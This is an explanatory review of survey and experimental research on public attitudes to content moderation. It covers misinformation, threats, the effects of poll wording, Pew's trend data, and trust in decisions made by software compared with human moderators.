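
Respondents were more willing to remove posts than to suspend the accounts that posted them. A warning was the most common choice for accounts, at 31% to 37% depending on the topic. Across all four topics, respondents chose a warning or a suspension 78% of the time, according to *Free speech vs. harmful misinformation*, a Max Planck Society press release about the experiment.

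The features that mattered most were the topic, the harm and whether the account had done it before. The next table gives each one's effect on support, in percentage points, averaged over the other features.

| Change in the case | Removal | Suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Topic: from climate change denial to Holocaust denial | +13 | +16 |
| Consequences: from none to severe | +9 | +19 |
| Behaviour: from first to repeated offence | +4 | +17 |

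Harm and repetition affected support for suspending accounts much more than support for removing posts. If the effects simply add up, respondents would be 36 percentage points more likely to suspend a repeat offender whose posts had severe consequences than a first offender whose posts had none, but only 13 points more likely to remove the posts. An author's record doesn't change whether a post is false, so there is little reason for it to affect removal. But the record is a clue to whether the author means to mislead people and will do it again. Kozyreva and colleagues compare it to character evidence in a trial.

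Respondents did not treat every consequence of a post as a harm. In the severe version of the election case, a violent demonstration followed the posts and five people died. In the medium version, the demonstration was peaceful and had no effect on either decision. When asked about a peaceful demonstration, 69% of respondents considered it slightly severe at most.

The account owner's identity, party and number of followers had little effect overall. Whether the posts were completely false or only misleading also made little difference. Misleadingness was the strongest predictor of removal in Atreja and colleagues' study, but their articles ranged from accurate to invented, and the raters had to work out which were which. Every case in the conjoint experiment was already false or misleading, so respondents had much less variation in truth to react to. People may first want to know whether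 a post is misleading and, if it is, care more about the damage than about the exact degree of falsehood.

The 58% to 71% support for removal may not reflect what people want platforms to do. Respondents could not choose to label or downgrade the posts, so some who chose removal may have preferred a label. The cases also stated what consequences the posts had led to. A real platform usually has to decide before any consequences occur, and even afterwards it can rarely trace a death to a post.

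### Insults, intolerance and threats

People are more reluctant to act on offensive posts unless the posts are extreme. *Toxic Speech and Limited Demand for Content Moderation on Social Media* (Pradel, Zilinsky and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three types of toxic speech. Uncivil speech is rude or vulgar. Intolerant speech attacks people for belonging to a group, or tries to silence or exclude them. Threatening speech announces an intention to hurt someone physically.

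They ran two experiments with US adults from Prolific, the survey site that Urman and colleagues used. Each person read one short post. In the first experiment, which had 5,130 participants, the posts were about LGBTQ people, billionaires or a pickup driver with Christian bumper stickers. In the second, which had 3,734, they were about a driver with a Democratic or Republican sticker. People were randomly assigned to see an uncivil, intolerant or threatening version, or one of two comparison posts. One comparison post mentioned the group without toxic language, and the other was a mild complaint about a film that mentioned no group. For example, the non-toxic post about billionaires complained about the constant coverage of their lifestyles. The uncivil version added an obscenity, the intolerant one called for abolishing billionaires, and the threatening one included a threat to punch them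 in the face.

Participants then chose one response for the platform: leave the post alone, label it, downgrade it, remove it or suspend the author's account. The table uses figures from the supplement to *Toxic Speech and Limited Demand for Content Moderation on Social Media*. Each cell shows the share who wanted any action, with the share who wanted removal or suspension in brackets.

| Target | No toxic language | Uncivil | Intolerant | Threatening |
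|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGBTQ people | 23% (5%) | 44% (15%) | 51% (18%) | 80% (52%) |
| Christian driver | 9% (2%) | 31% (7%) | 31% (10%) | 45% (14%) |
| Billionaires | 3% (0%) | 19% (4%) | 12% (2%) | 34% (9%) |
| Democratic driver | 7% (1%) | 32% (9%) | 32% (9%) | 61% (27%) |
| Republican driver | 5% (1%) | 25% (4%) | 24% (4%) | 55% (21%) |

In the first experiment, the share of participants who wanted platforms to act was about 19 percentage points higher for uncivil posts and for intolerant posts than for a post that mentioned the group without toxic language, and 42 points higher for threats. In the second experiment, the increases were about 22 points for incivility and intolerance and 52 for threats. At least two-thirds of participants still wanted platforms to leave uncivil and intolerant posts alone, except when the target was LGBTQ people. A majority favored removal or suspension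 only for the threat against LGBTQ people, and that majority was narrow.

Pradel and colleagues asked participants to rank "civil", "uncivil", "intolerant" and "threatening" by how well each described the post, and participants most often put the intended word first. So they recognised the intolerant posts as intolerant, but overall they wanted no more done about them than about swearing. Many scholars consider intolerance more serious than swearing because it denies people an equal place in public life.

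Demand for moderation is probably lower nationally than in these figures. Republicans tend to want less moderation, and they made up only 18% of the participants in the first experiment, compared with 42% in a large national election survey.

Pradel and colleagues repeated the LGBTQ experiment in November 2022, two weeks after Elon Musk bought Twitter. The gaps between the types of post were much the same, and they concluded that nothing important had changed, but support for action did rise. The share who wanted action rose from 51% to 63% for the intolerant post and from 44% to 55% for the uncivil one. The share who would remove the intolerant post rose from 11% to 23%. The increase could be a reaction to Musk's promises of looser moderation, or the two samples may have contained different kinds of people.

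### Does it matter who is attacked?

In Pradel and colleagues' first experiment, the target mattered about as much as the language. A threat against LGBTQ people drew 46 points more support for action than one against billionaires. But the threat against LGBTQ people also contained a slur and addressed them directly, and the others did neither. The November repeat added a version without the slur, worded like the threats against other groups. About 72% of participants wanted action on this version, according to the supplement's regression, compared with 83% for the original. The slur explains some of the gap, but 72% is far above the 34% for billionaires and 45% for the Christian driver.

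Other researchers have found that the target of a post matters less. In *Addressing Online Political Hostility*, a dissertation based partly on surveys in Denmark and the United States, Rasmussen (2023) reports that people consistently want to restrict extreme speech, whoever it attacks. They agree that a post's severity should determine whether it is restricted, but disagree about how severe it has to be.

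Solomon, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *Illusory interparty disagreement*, found results closer to Rasmussen's than to Pradel's. In December 2023, two months into the Israel–Hamas war, they ran a conjoint experiment in which 3,357 Americans imagined being in charge of a platform. Each respondent judged four descriptions of a series of posts about Black, Jewish, Palestinian or White people. The language ranged from criticism through incivility and dehumanisation to incitement. Respondents removed 60% of the posts about Black people, 59% of those about Jewish people, and 55% of those about Palestinians and White people. Both Democrats and Republicans supported removal more as the language became more severe, though Democrats wanted more removed overall. The party of a post's author had no clear effect, and it hardly mattered whether the author was a private citizen, a professor or an elected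 official.

Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation*, also found that severity had a large effect and the target a small one. In early 2019, they showed 1,390 Germans and 1,232 Americans eight invented posts each, styled like posts on a social media site. The posts discriminated against, vilified, insulted or threatened women, Muslim immigrants, or people on the political left or right, in either a moderate or an extreme form. For example, a moderate threat against women said they "should be punched in the face", and the extreme one said they "should be killed".

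On a scale of hatefulness from 0 to 100, respondents rated extreme threats 42 points higher than moderate discrimination. They rated attacks on Muslim immigrants only 7 points higher than attacks on conservatives, and attacks on women only 4 points higher. Support for some action by the platform was 34 points higher for extreme insults, and 55 points higher for extreme threats, than for moderate discrimination. The identity of the person who posted the attack made no detectable difference.

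Severity has a large effect on what people want done about a post, but they still disagree about what to do. About 60% of respondents thought the statement about punching women was very or extremely hateful, but no more than 52% wanted the platform to delete it. Americans wanted no action by the platform on 47% of all posts, and Germans on 37%. Both groups were more willing to delete posts than to impose harsh penalties on their authors. They chose a permanent ban for 11% or 12% of posts, loss of a job for about 4%, and prison for 2% in the United States and 4% in Germany. Germans chose fines much more often than Americans did (21% of posts versus 9%), perhaps because German courts do fine people for hate speech.

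*Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences*, which reports a later experiment on hate speech in ten countries, describes the earlier findings on targets as mixed. The findings probably conflict largely because the researchers compared different groups. Billionaires are powerful, and few people think a stranger's post puts them in danger. Solomon and colleagues' four ethnic groups are more alike, since people are born into all of them and most Americans have learned that ethnic abuse is wrong. A second reason may be that Solomon's and Munzert's respondents judged several posts in a row, while Pradel's saw only one. Someone who has just removed an attack on one group may feel bound to treat the next group the same way.

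Findings also conflict on how harshly people want to punish the author. Solomon and colleagues found that between 64% and 85% of respondents, depending on their party, would suspend or ban accounts that shared violent speech about an ethnic group. They contrast this with Pradel and colleagues' finding that fewer than 30% would suspend the author of a threat against LGBTQ people. They conclude from the two studies that Americans give more protection to groups defined by traits such as race and sexual orientation. But this can't explain the contrast, because LGBTQ people are such a group.

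Differences between the questions are a better explanation. Pradel's participants could choose only one response, so the 25% who picked removal could not also ask for a suspension. Solomon's respondents decided about the posts and the account separately, and the figure for accounts includes temporary suspensions. They also judged a series of posts rather than one, and Kozyreva and colleagues' results suggest that seeing repeated offences would by itself make suspension more popular.

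### Why people tolerate insults but not threats

Pradel and colleagues offer two explanations for the low demand to moderate incivility. One is that people have become used to it. Players of online games, for instance, often don't report abuse because they consider it banter or none of their business, and groups that are often abused may learn to cope without reporting it. The other is that people believe in free speech, particularly in the United States. On this view, people should put up with some offensive speech because restricting it would harm democracy more than tolerating it, and because they need to know what others think to answer them. Neither experiment tested these explanations.

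Swearing is also a poor indicator of whether a post is dangerous. An angry customer, a football fan and a protester may all use the same obscenity, and the protester may have a good reason to be angry. Pradel and colleagues cite philosophers who defend incivility as a tool of groups that powerful people would otherwise ignore. If a platform removed every rude post, it would remove many legitimate complaints too. The harm from rudeness depends largely on how readers take it, and a reader who dislikes it can scroll past.

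Scrolling past a threat does not make its target safer, because the danger comes from what the author may do. A threat can also drive people out of a discussion, so someone who values free speech has a reason to want it removed. Threats may be crimes, and platforms' rules forbid them, so people have two familiar standards to apply.

Dehumanising language is less direct, because someone who calls people vermin isn't announcing an attack. But it implies that those people don't deserve ordinary moral protection, and Solomon and colleagues cite evidence that people who see others as less than human are also more inclined to violence. This may be why their respondents were more willing to remove it than incivility, though less willing to remove it than incitement. The intolerant posts in Pradel and colleagues' study were much milder. They told a group to go away or keep quiet, which many participants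 may have taken as venting. So the low demand for action on intolerance in their study may not extend to the worst cases, and they say future experiments should include dehumanising posts.

### How do misleading and offensive posts compare?

People seem to judge both misleading and offensive posts largely by the harm they cause. A misleading post does most of its damage through readers who believe it. For example, a parent reads that a vaccine causes infertility and refuses it, and a child falls ill months later. An offensive post can hurt its target as soon as the target reads it. Respondents can therefore judge from a threat's wording how severe it is, but Kozyreva and colleagues had to tell them what a false post had led to. Similarly, a classifier can learn to recognise the wording of a threat, and a platform can count an account's past offences, but the text of a false claim rarely shows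 how many people will act on it.

People may disagree about whether a post is misleading even after looking at outside evidence, as Atreja and colleagues' raters did. Kozyreva and colleagues presented every claim as false or misleading, yet respondents who believed the claim themselves, or were unsure about it, were much less likely to remove the posts. People who agree that a claim is false may also disagree about what to do. *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts* (Appel, Pan and Roberts, 2023) found this disagreement between the parties over false headlines.

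Respondents shared some standards for judging offensive posts, even though no fact-checker can establish whether a post is offensive. Most of Pradel and colleagues' participants could tell a threat from an insult, and 84% of Americans and 90% of Germans in Munzert and colleagues' study wanted some sanction for extreme threats. By contrast, only one of the 368 articles in Atreja and colleagues' study drew more than 70% support for removal. Agreement may therefore depend more on how extreme a post is than on whether anyone can check it. The comparison is rough, since a sanction could be milder than removal and most of the articles were much less extreme than a death threat.

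Labels are the most popular measure for misleading articles and for most offensive posts, though many people would rather leave the offensive posts alone. Among Pradel and colleagues' participants who wanted some action in the first experiment, 59% chose a label for the uncivil post and 41% for the threat. More people chose removal or suspension as posts got worse. For the threat against LGBTQ people, suspension was slightly more popular than either removal or a label. A label makes more sense for a falsehood because it gives readers a reason to doubt the claim. Readers can already recognize a threat, and labeling it doesn't help the person threatened.

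Few people support downgrading as the only remedy. Pradel and colleagues' participants could choose only one response, and no more than about 12% chose downgrading for any post. Atreja and colleagues let raters combine measures. A majority of raters wanted to label 104 of the articles, and a majority also wanted to downgrade 70 of those. Meta's Community Notes label posts for American users but don't downgrade them.

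## Why do polls on moderation give such different figures?

Polls on moderation differ mainly because pollsters ask about different things. Support for removing posts ranges from about a third of Americans to more than four-fifths, and a single survey can produce nearly all of that range. In YouGov's *Social Media and Free Speech*, a survey of 1,156 adult citizens in January 2025, 81% thought a platform should remove a call to commit violence. Smaller majorities said companies have a responsibility to prevent hate speech or racist content (70%) and conspiracy theories or false information (61%). But only 33% chose deleting posts as the best response to false information, and 48% agreed that the internet should be "a free speech zone, where speech should be uncensored".

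At least 18% of the sample must therefore have wanted companies to prevent hate speech and also wanted an uncensored internet. People can want an uncensored internet as a general ideal and still expect a particular company to keep slurs off its site. Goldberg (2026) points out in *Free Speech Online* that 65% of respondents to the same survey agreed that free speech does not oblige platforms to amplify everyone's views.

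### Naming free speech

In October 2022, 73% of Americans told YouGov that social media companies should "suspend a user's account for posting hate speech". In December, Suffolk University and USA Today asked 1,000 people to choose whether platforms had "a responsibility to restrict hateful posts and disinformation" or should be "an open forum of free speech" even for hateful or inaccurate posts. Only 52% chose restriction, while 39% chose the open forum. Both results appear in *Half of Americans want social media companies to remove ‘misinformation’ and ‘hate’*, from the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), which campaigns and sues on behalf of free speech.

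Mentioning free speech seems to have changed Republicans' answers far more than Democrats'. In a YouGov poll that October, 80% of Democrats and nearly 60% of Republicans thought companies had a responsibility to prevent hate speech, according to AllSides' *Most Americans Support Censoring Hate Speech on Social Media* (2022). In Suffolk's poll, 79% of Democrats but only 24% of Republicans chose restriction. The comparison is rough because Suffolk's question also covered disinformation and Elon Musk bought Twitter between the two polls.

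FIRE calls Suffolk's question "a misleading binary", arguing that people can answer hateful posts instead of restricting them. It also points out that YouGov never mentioned free speech. Both criticisms are fair. YouGov's question omitted the downside of suspending accounts, while Suffolk's exaggerated the downside of restriction by treating it as the end of an open forum. FIRE's article is less useful as a guide to public opinion, because neither question is a neutral baseline for judging the other.

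Even questions that mention a downside of moderation can produce opposite majorities. In a 2021 survey by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that campaigns for free speech, 54% worried more that companies would censor truthful or legitimate debate, and 46% that they would not do enough about false information. But in YouGov's 2025 survey, 62% thought it worse to leave up harmful content than to remove "unharmful content", and 25% thought the reverse. "Legitimate debate" sounds worth protecting, while "unharmful content" could be as trivial as a holiday photo. "Unrestricted expression" may sound too permissive. In an October 2024 poll of voters, 71% wanted platforms to prioritize preventing false claims over it, according to Tech Policy Press' *Seeing Rising Election Misinformation, Americans Say Social Media Platforms May Bear Responsibility* (2024).

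A better objection from FIRE is that "hate" and "misinformation" lack clear definitions. Cato's survey supports this, since 79% of Democrats but only 8% of Republicans considered it definitely false that the 2020 election was stolen.

### Offering an alternative

In a Cato survey of 2,000 Americans, conducted with YouGov, 60% preferred companies to give users more choice and control over what they see, while 40% preferred them to do more to reduce everyone's exposure to offensive content or misinformation. Like Suffolk's question, this is a false choice, because a platform can offer filters and still remove threats. In the same survey, 63% said companies should remove false or misleading information, so at least 23% of respondents preferred user control and also wanted removal.

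When Cato listed several ways to deal with false information, only 38% chose removal. A YouGov survey and the *F.I.R.E./Ipsos Social Media Moderation Poll* (2024), which FIRE commissioned, later included similar lists.

| Poll | Sample | Question about false information | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cato Institute, 2021 | 2,000 | Should companies remove it? | 63% yes |
| Cato Institute, 2021 | Same people | How should companies deal with it? | 38% remove, 34% label, 6% downgrade, 22% do nothing |
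| FIRE/Ipsos, September 2023 | 1,028 | "What actions, if any, should social media companies take"? | 33% remove, 31% suspend or ban the account, 21% label, 4% downgrade, 9% do nothing |
| YouGov, January 2025 | 1,156 | Do companies have "a responsibility" to prevent users from spreading it? | 61% yes, 24% no |
| YouGov, January 2025 | Same people | What is "the best approach for social media companies to take"? | 33% delete, 36% add context, 7% make less visible, 8% do nothing, 16% not sure |

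A yes-or-no question counts everyone who would accept removal, while a list counts only those who prefer it to the other options. Cato's figure could therefore drop from 63% to 38% without any respondents changing their minds. The list results can also be summarized in very different ways. Cato stressed that 56% would only add a label or do nothing, but 78% wanted companies to do something.

The two 33% figures aren't comparable either. FIRE and Ipsos let people choose to suspend or ban the account. Those who did would presumably want the post removed too, and counting them brings support for hard moderation to 64%. YouGov offered no account penalties, but it offered two kinds of added context, one from fact-checkers and one from users, which gave people who prefer labels more options.

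Asking people to choose from a list also lowers support for automated moderation. In YouGov's *Social Media Preferences*, 49% called it good when they rated each method separately. In the January 2025 survey, only 17% picked it from a list of methods.

### Specifying the harm

Support usually rises when a question describes a concrete harm. Before the 2022 midterm elections, the Knight Foundation and Ipsos found that 49% of people wanted companies to be more aggressive in removing misinformation that broke their rules. But 83% wanted companies to restrict posts that gave voters the wrong election day, according to FIRE's account of the poll. The first question was also about whether companies should do more than they already were, so someone content with the existing rules could answer no to it and yes to the second.

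Specific examples can also reduce support for moderation. In the FIRE/Ipsos poll, only 10% would leave "offensive material" alone, but 24% would leave up a post saying that transgender people have a mental disorder (37% of Republicans and 11% of Democrats). People asked about offensive material can imagine whatever offends them, but a specific post may express a view they share.

Questions about a whole policy are even harder to interpret. In mid-January 2025, 72% of Americans thought it acceptable for platforms to remove inaccurate information about public health, according to Boston University's *Americans Expect Social Media Content Moderation* (2025). The same month, CivicScience's *Meta's Content Policy Changes Draw Mixed Reaction Amid Growing Trust* reported 36% in favour of Meta's new approach and 32% against. CivicScience's question combined community fact-checking with looser moderation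 of political content, so people who liked one and disliked the other had no good answer.

### Government or companies?

Americans are more willing to let companies restrict content than to let government do it, but the size of the gap depends on what government would be doing. In a Boston University survey of 1,003 adults in May 2024, 63% agreed with platforms removing unverified information, while only 28% agreed with the government regulating platforms (Burt Glass, *Leery of Government Regulation, Americans Want Social Media to Police Misinformation*, 2024). The two questions differed in what would be done as well as who would do it, so the 35-point gap exaggerates people's preference for companies.

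The verb in the question also matters. FIRE/Ipsos found that 65% thought it appropriate for the government to "request" that companies remove false or misleading posts. *Most Oppose Government Involvement in Social Media Censorship*, from America's New Majority Project, reports an undated poll in which 62% thought it inappropriate for government agencies to be involved in "censoring" content and individuals. FIRE opposes government pressure on platforms, yet it used the milder verb and published a result that went against its position. A sponsor's politics are a reason to check how its questions are worded, but not proof that its figures are wrong.

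### Pew's figures since 2018

Pew Research Center's repeated questions are the best evidence on whether opinion has changed. Respondents choose between restricting false information online, even if this limits freedom of information, and protecting that freedom, even if people can then publish falsehoods. Pew asks the same question about the US government and about technology companies. The table gives the percentage choosing restriction. The figures for Democrats and Republicans include people who lean towards each party.

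| Date | Sample | Government: all | Government: Democrats | Government: Republicans | Companies: all | Companies: Democrats | Companies: Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February–March 2018 | 4,734 | 39% | 40% | 37% | 56% | 60% | 48% |
| June 2023 | 5,115 | 55% | 70% | 39% | 65% | 81% | 48% |
| February–March 2025 | 5,123 | 51% | 58% | 43% | 60% | 73% | 47% |

The party figures for 2018 come from FIRE's *Majority of Americans want government and social media companies to police misinformation*, which quotes Pew. Pew also asked both questions in the summer of 2021, when 48% of adults supported restrictions by the government and 59% supported restrictions by companies. Among Democrats, support had already reached 65% for government restrictions and 76% for company restrictions, according to Pew Research Center's *How Americans view government restriction of false information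 online* (2021).

Pew Research Center's *Support dips for U.S. government, tech companies restricting false or violent online* (2025) reports that support for such restrictions rose until 2023 and then fell. Each survey included more than 5,000 people, so the falls of four and five points are larger than chance would normally produce. Democrats account for the fall and for most of the earlier rise. Overall support in 2025 was still higher than in 2018, and the gap between support for restrictions by companies and by government had shrunk from 17 points to 9.

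Support for restricting extremely violent content fell further. The share who wanted companies to act dropped from 71% in 2023 to 58% in 2025, and the share who wanted the government to act from 60% to 52%. Republican support for action by companies fell here too, from 61% to 51%.

Pew Research Center notes that Democrats' support for government restrictions was highest under Joe Biden and lowest under Donald Trump. Many may have based their answers on who would impose the restrictions. That can't fully explain why their support for restrictions by companies also fell, unless they thought the companies had moved closer to Trump. Meta had announced the end of its US fact-checking less than two months before the 2025 survey, but Pew's figures can't show whether this affected the answers.

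### What the polls of 2026 add

Pollsters in 2026 have mostly asked about subjects related to moderation, rather than moderation itself. The finding most easily mistaken for support for moderation comes from a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,505 adults, which finished on 3 August. Lange and Rozen (2026), in *Three in five Americans favor stronger oversight of social media companies*, report that 61% thought social media companies needed firmer oversight, including 71% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans.

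The poll concerned government rules for how the companies do business, especially with children. Two-thirds of respondents supported laws requiring age checks to keep under-16s off social media, and 85% thought it could be addictive for children. A parent who wants age checks may still want platforms to leave adults' posts alone. Firmer oversight could also mean stopping companies from removing as many posts. That may be why 62% of Republicans supported firmer oversight, although only 43% in Pew's 2025 survey wanted the government to restrict false information.

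This result is compatible with an older survey by Change Research (2026), a polling firm, which reports that Americans broadly oppose government oversight of social media. The findings can both hold because the firm questioned people a few weeks before Meta dropped its fact-checkers and used "oversight" to mean decisions about which speech platforms amplify or suppress.

Two other polls from 2026 are closer to the topic of moderation but differ on government involvement. In an April survey of 1,000 registered voters, 63% worried more about the federal government deciding what news and information to allow, while 32% worried more about disinformation. Napolitan News Service's *Fake News Is Less of a Threat Than Government Deciding What Is* (2026) reports a wider gap among Democrats (72% to 23%) than Republicans (52% to 45%), which fits the idea that opinions of government restrictions depend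 on who is in power. But Rasmussen Reports found that 49% of likely voters wanted federal action against online hate speech, up from 41% in 2022, according to Florida Daily's *Nearly Half Of U.S. Voters Support Federal Crackdown On Online ‘Hate Speech’*. Rasmussen's definition of hate speech included encouraging violence, which may have drawn support from people who would not back action against falsehoods.

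In Pew's June survey, 69% thought social media companies had too much power and influence in politics (St. Aubin, 2026, *Majority of Americans Say Social Media Companies, News Outlets Have Too Much*). People who think this might want companies to remove less content if they see removal as a use of that power, or more if they blame the companies for spreading lies. Pew also found that 53% put preventing inaccurate reporting ahead of press freedom, but this was about news organisations (Noveck, 2026, *Americans value press freedom, but new surveys show support for restrictions*). Neither result shows whether support for moderation by platforms has kept falling since early 2025.

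### Which comparisons are sound?

Comparisons are safest when the same pollster asks the same question at different times. Pew's series and two of the YouGov statements that Goldberg tracks can be compared this way. In the YouGov polls, agreement that platforms needn't amplify everyone's views rose from 59% to 65% between 2022 and 2025, while agreement that online speech should be uncensored barely changed, from 46% to 48%.

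Comparing the same people's answers to different questions is also useful, because a difference in date or sample can't explain a gap between the results. Cato's 63% and 38% are a good example, although an earlier question in a survey can influence the answers to a later one.

Comparisons between pollsters need more care. The questions should match on the type of content, the measure proposed, who would apply it and the choice of answers. Differences in sampling can also account for a few percentage points. Pew recruits its panel at random from residential addresses, while YouGov selects from volunteers and weights the results to resemble the population. The difference in answer choices alone rules out comparing Cato's 63% for removal in 2021 with YouGov's 33% for deletion in 2025. On one graph, support would appear to have halved in four years, but Cato found only 38% in 2021 when it offered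 a list of answers much like YouGov's.

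## Do people accept a decision made by software?

Most Americans accept software as one part of moderation, but very few want it to make most of the decisions. In experiments that compare software with human moderators, people usually either trust the humans somewhat more or see little difference. Their ratings of a moderator depend more on whether they agree with the decision than on whether a human or software made it, at least when the post divides opinion.

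### Opinion before chatbots

In November 2021, Pew Research Center asked 10,260 US adults about the computer programs that social media companies use to find false information. Of these adults, 38% thought the programs had been good for society, 31% thought they had been bad, and a similar share were not sure.

Only 6% of adults wanted programs to make most of the decisions about what is false. About a fifth wanted people to make most of them, and a majority wanted a mix of the two. Doubts about accuracy can't fully explain the preference for involving people. When Pew asked whether programs or people are better at finding false information, 22% said programs do worse, 19% said they do better, about a quarter saw no difference, and the largest group was not sure. So, at a minimum, close to half of adults wanted people involved but did not believe that programs do worse. They may want someone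 to answer for mistakes, or they may have picked the mix because it sounds safe.

Seven in ten respondents thought the programs were definitely or probably leading to censorship of political views, and 69% thought they were causing companies to remove news and information wrongly. Majorities of both parties believed this, though Republicans were much more likely to. At least 8% of respondents must have thought the programs were good for society despite leading to political censorship.

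When Pew asked people to choose between accurate and quick decisions, 69% wanted accurate ones, even if some false information stayed up longer, and 28% wanted quick ones. To meet this preference, a system like the one that downgraded Dana's post would need a higher threshold, or a person to check the post before the system acts on it. YouGov's respondents leaned toward speed in 2025, but YouGov asked about harmful content, and many false posts can stay up for a day without hurting anyone.

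People who had heard more about the programs liked them less. About half of those who had heard a lot called them a bad idea. A third thought they did a worse job than people, compared with 14% of those who had heard nothing. News coverage may concentrate on the software's mistakes, or people who already distrust it may follow the subject more closely. Among those who thought users have no control over what they see, 41% called the programs a bad idea, about twice the share among those who thought users have a lot of control.

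People are also reluctant to let software make decisions outside social media. In the same survey, majorities opposed letting algorithms make the final decision about who gets a medical treatment (70%), parole (64%), a job interview (60%) or a mortgage (56%).

### Software compared with human moderators

A poll about moderation software can't separate objections to the software from objections to moderation. Experiments that randomly vary who made the decision can.

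*Common sense or censorship* (Gonçalves, Weber and colleagues, 2021), one of the largest studies, found almost no difference between people's ratings of decisions attributed to a human and to an algorithm. In April 2020, 2,870 internet users in the United States, the Netherlands and Portugal saw a post that was either profane or hateful towards foreigners, followed by a notice that the platform had removed it. The notice named the moderator as either a staff member (John, in the American version) or an algorithm called ModerHate. Participants rated the decision on seven-point scales for the fairness of the outcome, the fairness of the process, legitimacy, trust and transparency.

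Whether a human or an algorithm removed the post made no detectable difference to the first four ratings. The sample was large enough that, for a profane post removed without explanation, the margins of error rule out a gap of much more than a quarter of a point in either direction. The post's content mattered far more, as Americans rated the removal of the hateful post 1.24 points fairer than the removal of the profane one. Participants rated the algorithm slightly more transparent than the human, although Gonçalves and colleagues had predicted the opposite because few people know how such systems work.

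Other researchers have found that people prefer humans to AI. *Can AI Enhance People's Support for Online Moderation* (Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2021) reports six experiments with 6,728 people in three countries. The researchers expected participants to favour AI, or humans working with AI, over humans alone, but participants saw humans as more just than AI. Some scenarios involved AI that wrote or recommended content, so the result is not only about moderation.

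Participants in a University of Vienna study also trusted human moderators more than AI overall, according to Barr, who summarised the study for the university. The study surveyed a representative sample of 572 Austrian internet users aged 18 to 69, who judged scenarios about comments in online discussions. The researchers varied whether the comment was an insult or misinformation, whether a human or an AI moderated it, whether the moderator gave an explanation, and how the moderator responded. The response could be deletion, a warning label, a reminder of the guidelines, or counterspeech, meaning a reply that argues against the comment. Barr reports that participants generally favoured deleting insults but preferred responses such as counterspeech for misinformation. Pradel and colleagues' American participants mostly wanted to leave rude posts alone, but the Austrian scenarios did not include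 that option.

*Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022) compared how legitimate people found moderation by software and by several kinds of human moderator. The researchers recruited 93 US Facebook users through Mechanical Turk and showed each of them four moderation decisions. The posts came from a set of nine real Facebook posts that might count as misinformation, hate speech or incitement, chosen mainly because people in an earlier survey disagreed about removing them. For each decision, the researchers randomly chose whether to say the post had stayed up or come down, and whether to attribute the decision to a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Participants learned only at the end that the decisions were invented.

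Pan and colleagues measured perceived legitimacy by adding up the answers to five questions, each on a five-point scale, for a total between 5 and 25. The questions covered satisfaction with the decision, trust in the moderator, the moderator's fairness, whether Facebook should keep using it, and whether it should have the authority to decide. The expert panel scored 1.8 points higher than the algorithm and 1.7 points higher than the jury.

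The algorithm scored 0.8 points lower than the contractor, but the margin of error was so wide that its true score could be anywhere from two points lower to slightly higher. Pan and colleagues had hoped to detect effects as small as half a point, but their sample was much too small for that. The lack of a clear difference between algorithms and contractors is therefore weak evidence that people see the two as equals.

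At the end, participants compared all four moderators. 51% chose the algorithm as the most impartial, while 9% chose the contractor. They were more divided on trust, with 30% naming the algorithm the most trustworthy of the four and 34% the least. Of those who named it least trustworthy, half wrote that it lacked some human ability, such as understanding context, and 40% wrote that it performed badly.

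Ozanne, Bhandari and colleagues (2022), in *Shall AI moderators be made visible*, tested whether reactions to AI moderation depend on how clear the case is. According to a Cornell University release on Newswise, they told nearly 400 participants that the study was a trial of a new site for sharing pictures of food. The site was a simulation, and programs played all the other users. Over two days, participants saw one of these users harass another in words that were either plainly harsh or ambiguous. They also saw that the comment had been moderated, which the site attributed to other users, to an AI or to no specific source.

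When the comment was ambiguous, participants trusted the decision less if an AI had made it and thought the system was less accountable. When the harassment was clear, they trusted all three sources about equally. The moderator's identity made no difference to how fair or objective they thought the moderation was. So people can doubt a particular decision by an AI without thinking that the AI is biased.

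### What people do after a removal

Participants in these experiments judged what a moderator had done to someone else. On Reddit, where volunteers run the communities with the help of bots, researchers can observe people whose own posts were removed. In *Who, Why, and How*, Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) analysed 11.8 million moderation messages sent to Reddit users from 2021 to 2025, comparing those from bots, individual moderators, and shared accounts that represent a community's whole moderation team.

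Zhou and colleagues estimated each user's probability of "compliance", which they defined as neither cutting back sharply on posting nor continuing to break rules. It was 4.5 percentage points higher after a message from a bot than after one from an individual, and 7.8 points higher than after one from a team account. Most of the difference arose because fewer users cut back sharply on posting after a bot's message. The researchers suggest that users take a bot's decision less personally, while a team account gives them nobody in particular to argue with.

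However, bots mostly do different work from human moderators. More than half of the bots' messages concerned the user's account, which might be new, unverified or low in karma (Reddit's score for approval from other users), compared with only about 15% of individual moderators' messages. A newcomer whose post a bot rejects for low karma has little reason to feel judged and may come back later. The gap remained when Zhou and colleagues compared messages about the same broad kind of problem, and it was widest for harmful or illegal content. But within each category, bots and people may have dealt with different posts, often in different communities. The researchers also identified bots only by usernames containing "bot" or "auto". In addition, people can follow a rule next time while still resenting how a moderator enforced it.

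### Why the results conflict

The studies compared software with different human alternatives, and on different kinds of post.

| Study | Human alternative | Posts | How software compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gonçalves and colleagues | Platform employee | Clearly profane or hateful | Little or no difference in fairness, trust or legitimacy |
| Ozanne and colleagues | Other users | Clear harassment | About the same trust |
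| Ozanne and colleagues | Other users | Ambiguous harassment | Less trust, less accountability |
| Pan and colleagues | Expert panel | Contested | 1.8 points lower |
| Pan and colleagues | Paid contractor | Contested | 0.8 points lower, possibly by chance |
| Pan and colleagues | Jury of users | Contested | No detectable difference |
| Zhou and colleagues | Volunteer moderators | Reddit rule violations | More compliance afterwards |

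People's preference for human decisions depends partly on which humans they have in mind. Participants in Pan and colleagues' survey valued experts' training, even though it gave them little information about who the experts were. They worried that contractors would follow their own beliefs or the company's agenda, and that randomly chosen users could be "just about anybody". When pollsters ask only about decisions by "people", respondents may imagine either a careful specialist or an underpaid worker with a few seconds for each post.

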